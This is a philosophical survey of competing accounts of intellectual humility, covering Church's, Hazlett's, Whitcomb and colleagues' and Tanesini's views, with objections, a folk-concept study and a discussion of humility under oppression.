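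Church therefore replaces firmness with the support that people *attribute* to their beliefs. He calls this support "positive epistemic status", which Church and Barrett explain as whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. They leave open whether it is evidence, the reliability of one's eyesight, or something else. On the third version, a humble person attributes to her beliefs the support that she ought to. But this doesn't explain what she ought to attribute, and "attributing" suggests a deliberate exercise, whereas a humble person may never stop to assess her beliefs. So in the fourth version she *accurately tracks* the support that her beliefs actually have, consciously or not.

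The last change deals with the case of Aaron, who buys a cordless phone because of its excellent reviews. He has no way of knowing that the manufacturer uses bots to post four glowing reviews for every bad one. If the fake reviews give his belief little real support, he overrates the belief and counts as arrogant, which is absurd. In Church's final version, intellectual humility is accurately tracking what one could "non-culpably" (blamelessly) take to be the support for one's beliefs.

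Suppose three housemates believe that their boiler has stopped because the pressure is low. They have all seen the gauge, and they remember the same thing happening last winter. Suppose also that a person could blamelessly rate the support for this belief at 70 out of 100 (the numbers here are invented). Ravi rates it at 98 and is arrogant about this belief. Ruth rates it at 25 and is servile about it. Nadia rates it at 70 and gets it right. Now suppose that the gauge is faulty, though nobody could have guessed, and that the real support is only 20. Ruth's figure is now the closest to the truth, but on the final version of the account she is still servile and Nadia still gets it right.

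Nadia could correctly judge how well supported one of her beliefs is without being a humble person. Church and Barrett point out that nearly everyone does this for some beliefs, especially those that are obviously well or badly supported. They are inclined to require accuracy across a wide range of beliefs rather than great precision about a few, but they leave the question open until there is more psychological evidence.

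The word "non-culpably" matters more than the example of Aaron's phone suggests. Julia's belief in God is well supported in Hazlett's story, so on Church's fourth version she fails to track its support when she suspends judgement on it. On the final version she may be blameless, because Maria's disagreement gives her a good reason for doubt. But the word also makes the account less definite, because several estimates of a belief's support might be blameless. Someone who grew up in a closed sect might blamelessly rate the support for its doctrines very highly, and Church would have to call him humble or explain what he should have done differently.

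### Humility or some other virtue?

Whitcomb and colleagues called the version about firmness a "non-starter". They said that believing things as firmly as they merit is just having justified beliefs, which is too general to be the same as humility. They did not make this objection to Hazlett's definition, which is more specific. Church's final version also mostly avoids it, because it concerns a person's assessment of her beliefs and not the beliefs themselves. Church also says he wouldn't mind if humility turned out to be a very broad virtue.

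Others have told Church that he is really describing intellectual honesty, or, as Jay Wood suggested, accuracy or firmness. Church replies that philosophers don't agree on what humility is, and that his critics don't agree on what he has confused it with. This is a weak defence, because his critics could all be right that he isn't describing humility even if they disagree about what he is describing.

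A harder objection is that someone can judge his own beliefs accurately and still lack intellectual humility. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a man who correctly believes that his opinions on current affairs are wholly unjustified. He nevertheless pretends to be well informed, makes pronouncements on economics and foreign policy, turns hostile when questioned, and tears other people down to feel better about himself. They offer the case against Hazlett's account, but the man also meets Church's condition.

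Hazlett has a partial answer. He distinguishes intellectual humility from *dialectical* humility, a virtue of conversation that consists in admitting that one may be wrong and that the other side may be reasonable. He expects the two to go together in sincere people. Since this man is not sincere, Hazlett could say that he has the first virtue but lacks the second. Church could likewise blame the man's behaviour on dishonesty and spite. But Mary, who says "I don't know that book" while everyone else nods, is a model of humility because she admits her ignorance. The others may be just as aware of theirs. If accurate judgement were enough for humility, she would then be no humbler than they are.

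### The social side, and what ordinary people think

Church takes more seriously the complaint that his account leaves out how humble people treat others. One of his replies is to claim only that humility requires tracking the support for one's beliefs, so that a social condition could be added. This would also deal with the bluffer, but the account would no longer be a full definition. Church and Barrett suggest instead that the social side may already be present, because the support for a belief can depend on other people. If someone I ought to defer to disagrees with me, I should rate my belief as less well supported. That explains why a humble person listens to experts, but not why she is civil to people who know less than she does.

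Church's boldest reply is that humility may have no social side. He imagines someone like Sheldon Cooper, the socially oblivious physicist in the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, who strikes everyone as arrogant but might be kind-hearted. He also imagines an American who tips generously in China, where (he has heard) a tip is an insult. The tipper looks like a jerk but isn't one. Both examples show that a person can break social rules without being arrogant, but contempt for other people is not a mistake about etiquette. Church also excuses these people because they mean well, and meaning well is an attitude to others that his definition doesn't mention.

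Church also helped find evidence that most people do think of humility as partly social. *Implicit theories of intellectual virtues and vices* (Samuelson, Jarvinen and colleagues, 2015) reports three online studies, each with 335 to 355 adults recruited through American-style crowdwork. In the first, each person listed ten characteristics of an intellectually humble, a wise or an intellectually arrogant person. In the second, new participants rated how characteristic each description was, from 1 to 7. In the third, another group sorted the fifty highest-rated descriptions into piles by similarity, and the researchers analysed statistically which ones people tended to put together.

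The descriptions of the humble person formed three groups. The table gives their average ratings, along with those of two phrases that the researchers added from philosophical and psychological theories.

| Description of an intellectually humble person | Average rating (1–7) |
| --- | --- |
| Humble and modest ("doesn't brag", "not a showoff") | 5.73 |
| Intelligent and fond of learning ("curious", "logical") | 5.49 |
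| Respectful and considerate ("kind", "good listener") | 5.37 |
| Added phrase: "accurate self-assessment" | 4.96 |
| Added phrase: "disregard for social status" | 4.55 |

Participants mainly distinguished between descriptions related to knowledge and descriptions related to other people, and two of the three groups of descriptions were social. "Accurate self-assessment", the phrase closest to Church's account, scored slightly below "easy going", which counts against the claim that his account matches the ordinary concept. The results support Roberts and Wood's low-concern account no better. Samuelson and colleagues think that the high rating for modesty fits that account, but participants rated the phrase about status itself even lower than "accurate self-assessment".

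However, the study can't settle what humility is, because people also list traits that merely go with it. "Smart" was the most common description of all three types, including the arrogant one, and nobody thinks that being friendly or polite makes someone intellectually humble. Church can say that respect for others also merely goes with humility, but he needs an argument for this because he presents his account as following our intuitions.

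### Can anyone measure it?

The psychologists Don Davis and Joshua Hook object that Church's account is no use "in the trenches", meaning in research, therapy and conversations between people of different faiths. They call it a "goldilocks definition", because a person counts as humble only if several things are just right, including that false evidence has not misled him. They doubt anyone could measure this. They also complain that the account assumes an all-knowing point of view. Most people think the evidence favours their own view of God, so asking who has judged it correctly leads to a stalemate. Davis and Hook would rather ask whether people are willing to understand how the other side weighs the evidence.

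Church answers that real life is messy, and that a definition designed for easy measurement may miss the virtue. Psychologists can still measure traits that go with humility, such as a lack of dogmatism. In *Trenches, Evidence, and Intellectual Humility* (2018), Church adds that he never restricted support to evidence in a narrow sense, and that his account helps explain why religious disagreements are so hard to resolve.

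He is right that a trait can be real and hard to measure. But complexity is only part of the problem, because a psychologist also has to know that 70 is the right figure to score Nadia. For factual questions, researchers can use a rough substitute by asking people how sure they are of many answers and checking how often they are right. There is no such check for belief in God, and a researcher who chose any figure would be taking sides in the dispute.

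### Dogmatic believers

Religious belief also tests whether judging their own beliefs accurately makes people better thinkers. Dormandy (2018), in *Does Epistemic Humility Threaten Religious Beliefs?*, describes a Christian whose central beliefs are stipulated to be true but who holds them dogmatically. She keeps them despite evidence against them that she can't answer, explains away or overlooks other such evidence, and avoids places where she might encounter it. She might still claim to be humble on the doxastic account, as long as she recognises what state her beliefs are in.

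Dormandy objects first that the account gives people no reason to improve. Someone who realises that her beliefs are unreasonable meets the account's standard for humility even if she leaves them as they are. She might hold the Kierkegaardian view that God demands unreasonable beliefs as a test of trust. Dormandy also objects that the account fails to exclude the vices on either side of humility. The believer may ignore contrary evidence out of arrogance, because she thinks herself above correction, or out of servility, because she is deferring to her community. In either case she could still be right about how she formed her beliefs.

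Church holds that a person can be both dogmatic and humble, so he would not regard every such case as a counterexample. And most real dogmatists would fail his test. As Dormandy says, people who see only one side of the evidence are badly placed to assess their own beliefs. If they have avoided the other side on purpose, they are also to blame for their inflated estimates, so the "non-culpably" clause doesn't excuse them.

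By contrast, the believer who knows that her faith is unreasonable resembles Tim, except that she has chosen her condition. She doesn't seem guilty of I-know-better arrogance, because she freely admits that her belief goes beyond the evidence. Dormandy's first objection fits her better. If humility is supposed to help people find the truth, hers should affect what she believes or investigates, and it doesn't. Dormandy argues that owning her limitations would serve her better even by her own standards. Dogmatism protects her false beliefs about side issues along with her true central ones, and if she ever notices that something is wrong, she may abandon them all.

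### Hazlett's later view and false humility

Hazlett has since moved closer to Whitcomb and colleagues' view. In *False Intellectual Humility* (2020), he defines intellectual humility as excellence in attributing intellectual weakness to oneself, at the right time and in the right way. Weakness now includes ignorance, uncertainty, confusion, poor memory and faults such as closed-mindedness, as well as beliefs that are less reasonable than they seem. But he still doesn't require people to own their weaknesses, in the sense of taking responsibility for them.

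This version better explains why the bluffer isn't humble, since Hazlett says that humble people *admit* what they don't know, and a man who feigns expertise doesn't admit his ignorance to others. The version has more trouble with Whitcomb and colleagues' sophomore, who admits his weaknesses but doesn't care about them. If he admits them at the right moments, it is hard to see what he lacks on Hazlett's view.

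Admitting weakness is a mark of humility, so people can fake humility by admitting weakness insincerely. Hazlett defines false intellectual humility as pretended humility that conceals arrogance. The pretence needn't fool anybody, and it needn't be deliberate, because arrogant people often don't know that they are arrogant. One form is an insincere claim of ignorance. Hazlett's main example is Donald Trump's call in 2015 to stop Muslims entering the United States until the country's representatives could "figure out what the hell is going on". He also cites Hillary Clinton's remark in 2008 that there was no basis, "as far as I know", for the claim that Barack Obama was a Muslim. Hazlett argues that Trump was insincere whether he was sure that Muslims were dangerous or knew that nothing was going on, but this leaves out the possibility that Trump was unsure.

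Hazlett finds the same pattern in three kinds of thinking that people often mistake for scepticism. Conspiracy theorists say that they are only asking questions, but they are already sure that there is a conspiracy and will let nothing count against it. "Amateurists", his name for people who have had enough of experts, believe the opposite of what the experts say instead of suspending judgement, because they overrate either their own research or their ability to pick a better source. Most climate "sceptics", in his opinion, believe that humans are not changing the climate, rather than merely doubting that they are, and so presume that their own methods are better than those of science. He finds examples on the left as well as the right, including the preference for food without genetically modified ingredients.

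Hazlett tests professed scepticism by asking what the doubter believes instead, since a real sceptic would have no opinion. The test works well for the conspiracy theorist but is less reliable for another of his examples, the British voter who dismissed economists' warnings and voted to leave the European Union. Hazlett infers that this voter must have believed that leaving would do no economic harm, since mere doubt would be a poor reason to vote for it. But someone who professed ignorance about the economic effects could have been sincere and voted to leave for the sake of sovereignty.

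## How humility differs from arrogance and servility

Arrogant people tend to downplay their weaknesses and overrate their strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues hold that humility corrects only the first fault, while proper pride corrects the second. They place each virtue between its own forms of arrogance and servility.

| | Too much attention and owning | The right amount | Too little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
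| Strengths | Arrogance | Proper pride | Servility |
| Limitations | Servility | Humility | Arrogance |

A translator, for example, could be arrogant by constantly admiring her French or by ignoring the gaps in her German. She could be servile by fretting about her German or by playing down her French. If she has proper pride, she thinks of her French when someone needs it, judges it accurately and uses it. She credits it for her good translations, is glad to have it and wants to keep it up.

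### Why keep strengths out of humility?

The philosopher Jorge Garcia holds that humble people also play down their talents and are unimpressed by them. Whitcomb and colleagues consider similarly widening their definition of humility to include properly owning one's strengths. They decide against it because of the example of an able student who rarely speaks in class, wrongly thinks she doesn't understand the material, and credits others for her group's success. On the wider definition, she isn't humble enough and would become humbler by being more impressed with herself, which seems wrong. Whitcomb and colleagues say that she lacks proper pride.

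The example is a good reason not to require humble people to own their strengths fully. But it doesn't count against a weaker condition, that humble people don't *over*-own them. The student meets this condition and a braggart doesn't. Whitcomb and colleagues don't discuss this option, which would make their definition less tidy but avoid a difficult problem.

### Humble and arrogant at once

A man could constantly brag that he is cleverer than everyone else and take intense pleasure in thinking about his accomplishments, yet also know his limitations, admit them and try to correct them. Whitcomb and colleagues' scheme implies that he is both humble and arrogant, which sounds impossible.

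They raise this problem themselves and point out that their scheme already excludes half of it, because nobody can both own and under-own their limitations. Arrogance about strengths remains, and they argue that a humble person who was fully rational could not have it:

1. The mental states of a fully internally rational person cohere. Her beliefs are consistent and she believes whatever follows from them, it is possible to satisfy all her desires together, and her feelings fit her beliefs and one another. She doesn't, for example, resent an action that she considers wholly proper.
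2. Every limitation corresponds to a strength, and every strength to a limitation.
3. So if she properly attends to and owns a limitation, coherence requires her to do the same with the matching strength.
4. Nobody who properly owns a strength is arrogant about it.
5. Therefore, a humble person who is fully internally rational is not arrogant.

Suppose Ines's memory is better than about 95% of people's, which is a strength, and worse than about 5% of people's, which is a limitation. If she owns the limitation, it would be incoherent for her not to own the strength. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that real people are partly irrational, so they don't find it surprising that someone could be humble and arrogant at once.

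The claim that limitations and strengths come in pairs is plausible for memory because people can be ranked on it. But the person with the best memory has no matching limitation, at least compared with other people, so the argument doesn't rule out her being arrogant about it. Some of the limitations that Whitcomb and colleagues list are also not positions on a scale. Forgetting an appointment, for example, is a mistake, and it is hard to say which strength it corresponds to.

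The step from coherence to proper owning is weaker still. Suppose Otto and Ines have equally good memories and know exactly how good their memories are. Both regret that their memories aren't better, and both write down their appointments. Ines is quietly glad of her memory, while Otto thinks about his all day and mentions it at every dinner. Otto's beliefs are consistent, and he can consistently want both to improve and to be admired. Coherence keeps him from overestimating his memory, but for Whitcomb and colleagues arrogance also includes caring too much about a strength. Their notion of coherence doesn't determine how much delight a memory at the 95th percentile deserves. They could add that rational people care about things in proportion to their importance, but that is a claim about having good values, not about consistency.

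Church objects that few people are fully rational, so the argument allows nearly everyone to be humble and arrogant at once. He imagines hearing that Christopher is a kind and humble man, but an arrogant jerk. We would think that the speaker had contradicted himself, not that Christopher must be less than fully rational. Church accepts that someone can be arrogant about basketball and humble about astrophysics, and his objection concerns people who are both about the same subject.

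Christopher sounds impossible partly because we usually use "humble" and "arrogant" to describe a person's whole character. But a man can always admit when he is wrong and still constantly tell people how clever he is. The disagreement is over whether admitting mistakes so readily is enough to make him humble. Most people would probably say no, and Whitcomb and colleagues can't easily dismiss that intuition because they rely on a similar one about the able student.

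Church adds that their account allows someone to be both humble and servile, by owning her limitations properly while failing to notice the matching strengths. He doubts that an appeal to rationality could rule this out, since a rational person need not attend to everything that follows from her beliefs. If he is right, this also weakens the argument about arrogance, which assumes that coherence makes a person attend to the matching strength. But it is less odd for someone to be humble and servile than humble and arrogant. People do describe someone as humble but too self-effacing, and Whitcomb and colleagues could say this of the able student if she owns her real limitations.

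### Tanesini's account: modesty and self-acceptance

On Tanesini's account, humility concerns strengths as well as limitations. It combines *modesty* about one's intellectual successes with *self-acceptance* of one's limitations, and it doesn't require people to rate their strengths correctly. A modest person values her successes for their contribution to knowledge, not for what they do for her reputation or self-esteem. A self-accepting person cares about her limitations because they get in the way of knowledge, so she admits them and tries to remedy or work around them. A student who hides his confusion by repeating the textbook word for word knows his limitation but doesn't accept it.

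Tanesini uses "proper pride" more narrowly than Whitcomb and colleagues do, to mean a concern to receive the credit one is due. Someone can be modest about an innate talent but not properly proud of it, because it isn't an achievement. Modest people may still seek recognition that others have wrongly denied them, if they do so to maintain their self-respect or to correct a community that ignores what they know.

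Modesty and self-acceptance both consist of attitudes, in a sense that Tanesini takes from social psychology. An attitude is an overall liking or disliking that a person forms from her beliefs, feelings and past behaviour. In *Precis*, a summary of her 2021 book *The Mismeasure of the Self*, Tanesini (2024) gives the example of her yacht. She believes it is comfortable and fast, feels joy and occasionally fear when sailing it, and regularly checks the tides. Her liking for the yacht sums all this up, so she doesn't have to decide every summer whether she enjoys sailing it.

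An attitude is strong if its object reliably triggers the feeling, however mild. Someone who feels slightly pleased whenever she sees ice cream has a strong attitude to it, whereas someone who loathes spinach but only occasionally reacts to it has a weak one. Strong attitudes guide behaviour across many situations, which is one reason Tanesini thinks they can make up a virtue.

People also have attitudes to their own memories, skills and theories. These attitudes may serve a need to gain knowledge, express one's values, protect one's self-esteem or fit in. Tanesini defines intellectual humility as a cluster of strong attitudes to one's own mind and its parts that serve the needs to gain knowledge and express one's values, together with the beliefs and feelings those attitudes are based on. A humble person likes the parts of her mind that seem to have helped her learn and dislikes those that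 seem to have hindered her, and in doing so expresses a commitment to truth and understanding.

The need an attitude serves can change. Suppose people expect a boy to be good at solving problems because of a stereotype about his group. They praise his successes and excuse his failures, so he forms a high opinion of his ability, and at first this may be an honest response to the evidence. As he grows up, he fails at some problems and sees other people solve them. If his opinion stays as high, he is probably discounting the evidence to feel good about himself, and he is no longer modest.

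So a humble person can be wrong about herself. A scientist who mistakenly thinks her discovery is a turning point in cancer treatment may still be modest if her mistake is honest. The able student may also be humble if bad teaching misled her about her abilities. If she adopted a low opinion of herself to fit in, Tanesini would say she isn't humble. The remedy would be to judge her abilities for a better reason, not to try to be more impressed with them.

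Tanesini (2016), in *Teaching Virtue*, compares two scientists who are delighted by a hard-won discovery. The modest one is relieved that the discovery has been made, and the arrogant one is relieved that *she* made it. Most real scientists would surely feel both. Tanesini says that modest attitudes serve *exclusively* the needs for knowledge and for the expression of values. By that standard, very few people would be modest. It would be more realistic to ask whether a scientist cares more about the discovery being made or about making it herself when the two conflict, for example when a rival publishes the result first.

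### One virtue or two?

A person can have either modesty or self-acceptance without the other. "Cocky" people have a high opinion of their abilities, yet some of them are very open to criticism from anyone they regard as a peer. Fanatics may be modest about their own importance, even in how they dress and eat, but unable to see that they might be mistaken. Each has only one of the two parts of humility, so Tanesini doesn't have to call the cocky person both humble and arrogant.

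In her 2018 paper, Tanesini nevertheless counts humility as one virtue because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict. Someone who accepts her limitations will find it hard to keep an inflated view of her successes, and someone who becomes modest is likely to start noticing her limitations. This argument is more believable than the one from full rationality, because it requires only that accepting one's limitations and being modest tend to go together. But that is a weak reason for calling them one virtue, since Tanesini also thinks that modesty encourages generosity, which she treats as a separate virtue.

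In her 2021 book, she drops the claim and treats humility as an aggregate of two virtues that people usually, but not always, have together. A person still needs both to be humble, so humility remains incompatible with arrogance.

### The motives behind the vices

Tanesini argues that humble people differ from arrogant and servile people in why they judge themselves as they do, and she rejects the view that humility is a midpoint between arrogance and servility. A very talented man can be arrogant even if he is right about how talented he is. Her 2016 paper attributes arrogance to a need to protect self-esteem and self-abasement to a need to fit in. Her 2021 book extends this account to a larger set of vices.

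| Need behind the self-evaluation | Favourable evaluation | Unfavourable evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be accurate | Modesty | Acceptance of limitations |
| To protect self-esteem | Arrogance | Timidity, fatalism |
| To be accepted by others | Vanity, narcissism | Servility, self-abasement |

Tanesini compares arrogance to a fight response and timidity to flight. Her example of vanity is the academic who opens a new book in his field and first checks the index for his own name. Servile people seek acceptance by praising the powerful and lowering themselves. They may even consider their readiness to defer an intellectual strength, because it gets them accepted.

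The scheme separates people whom Whitcomb and colleagues would put together. Two students who underrate themselves might both keep quiet in a seminar, one because she fears looking stupid and the other because she wants the professor to like her. The scheme also accounts for Saul, the castaway who is certain of all his dermatological judgements, since he can protect his self-esteem with nobody else around. Tanesini distinguishes arrogance from haughtiness, which involves feeling superior to particular people. A purely arrogant person, like Faust, no longer compares himself with others, because he behaves as if he were a different kind of being.

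However, motives are hard to observe, as Tanesini acknowledges. She warns that anyone who accuses another person of a vice runs a serious risk of being wrong. Her account may therefore be right about what arrogance is but of little use for identifying it.

In *Having the measure of self and world* (2023), Tanesini responds to four critics, Ashton, Battaly, McGlynn and Simion. One objection is that her account depends too much on what goes on inside a person. For example, it counts people as humble even if a cognitive impairment makes their self-assessments consistently wrong, as long as they want those assessments to be accurate. Some defenders of the limitations-owning account require humble people to judge their limitations reliably. Tanesini's view seems fairer as a judgement of character, since the impairment isn't a form of conceit. But people who can't identify their limitations can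 do little to correct for them, so their humility will be of little use to them as thinkers.

The critics also doubt Tanesini's remedy for the vices. She thinks that admirable role models can backfire, because arrogant people look for similarities between themselves and the role model and congratulate themselves. She would instead ask people to choose some of their values and explain why they hold them. Psychologists have found that this exercise makes people less defensive. This could remove a reason for misjudging oneself, but it is less clear how it would make anyone want to be accurate.

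McElroy-Heltzel (2022), in *Epistemic Virtues and Vices as Attitudes*, worries that a definition of humility that leaves out a motivation to learn and the way people treat others could include vicious forms of it. Tanesini (2022), in *Replies to Vrinda Dalmiya and Stacey McElroy-Hetzel*, answers that anyone who wants an accurate view of herself must want to learn about her limitations. She admits that such a person might despair of overcoming them, so she says that true humility also requires hope. She also concedes that she has assumed, without providing evidence, that humble attitudes to different parts of the mind cluster together in the same people. If they don't, few people will be humble in general, rather than just about their memory or their mathematics.

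### Do oppressed people need humility?

When the women in a research lab heard that a colleague of Whitcomb and his co-authors planned to study humility, they told him that white men needed more of it, implying that oppressed people don't. Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and became a leading abolitionist, recalled meeting religious Black people in the South who believed that God required them to "wear their chains with meekness and humility", a belief he called nonsense.

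Whitcomb and colleagues ask how it can ever be wrong to act humbly if humility is a virtue and acting virtuously is acting well. They see the same puzzle whenever one side is dramatically in the right and the other in the wrong, as when someone confronts a neo-Nazi or a flat-earther.

They answer with their distinction between the trait of humility, which can be excessive, and the virtue, which requires good judgement about when to be humble. Douglass was right about the trait, because too much of it may lead people to defer to their oppressors, but submission is never part of the virtue. They still think oppressors need the virtue more than the oppressed, who have more need of courage, self-respect and, above all, pride; and sometimes laws and schools matter more than anyone's virtues.

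Whitcomb and colleagues still think humility can help people who are in the right. It can make them more willing to accept help in resisting oppression and keep them from concluding that their opponents are monsters. It can also strengthen them, because someone who exaggerates her limitations may not resist at all. They suggest that humility may have helped Douglass to reject the abolitionist slogan "no union with slaveholders" and to say that he would unite with anybody to do right. They are more hesitant about anger, and don't try to settle the dispute between Martin Luther King, who advised against hating one's enemies, and the writer bell hooks, who called Black people's rage at white supremacist aggression an appropriate response to injustice.

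The philosopher Robin Dillon finds it almost sinister to praise humility for its usefulness to others, given how often people have urged it on those they dominated. Whitcomb and colleagues reply that she means lowliness and submissiveness, which they count as servility. Their reply is consistent, but it answers her objection largely by definition. If the virtue includes knowing when to be humble, it can't lead anyone to be humble when they shouldn't be. But an enslaved man whose master tells him to be humble still needs to know which of his supposed limitations are real, and he can't learn that from the definition.

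Their separation of humility from proper pride is more useful here, because it lets them say that oppressed people often need a better view of their strengths without calling this a need for more humility. Tanesini likewise thinks that humility can support self-respect only alongside pride. She adds that members of subordinated groups are more at risk of servility and timidity, and members of dominant groups more at risk of arrogance. Ashton, in *Measuring the self and measuring the world*, broadly approves of this approach to the social causes of vice but asks for more explicit detail in places.

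Dalmiya (2022), in *Measure for Measure*, connects Tanesini's account with feminist work on people who are harmed as knowers. As Tanesini describes Dalmiya's view, humility should include a concern for everyone's intellectual flourishing if it is to help liberate people. Tanesini replies that this concern belongs to a different virtue, justice. A scientist can be humble about her achievements without caring much about how other people's minds develop, as long as she doesn't try to take credit for their work. Humility supports self-respect under oppression, but people need other virtues to fight injustice.

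Whitcomb and colleagues make a stronger claim, that humility can help oppressed people resist the belief that they are inferior, because that belief goes beyond their evidence. This is true of someone who has good evidence of her abilities but is tempted to ignore it. But an unjust society also distorts the evidence, by giving some people worse schooling and then treating their results as proof of what they can do. A girl in such a society might judge herself honestly and still wrongly conclude that she has no talent for mathematics. A good teacher might correct her mistake, but more humility wouldn't.
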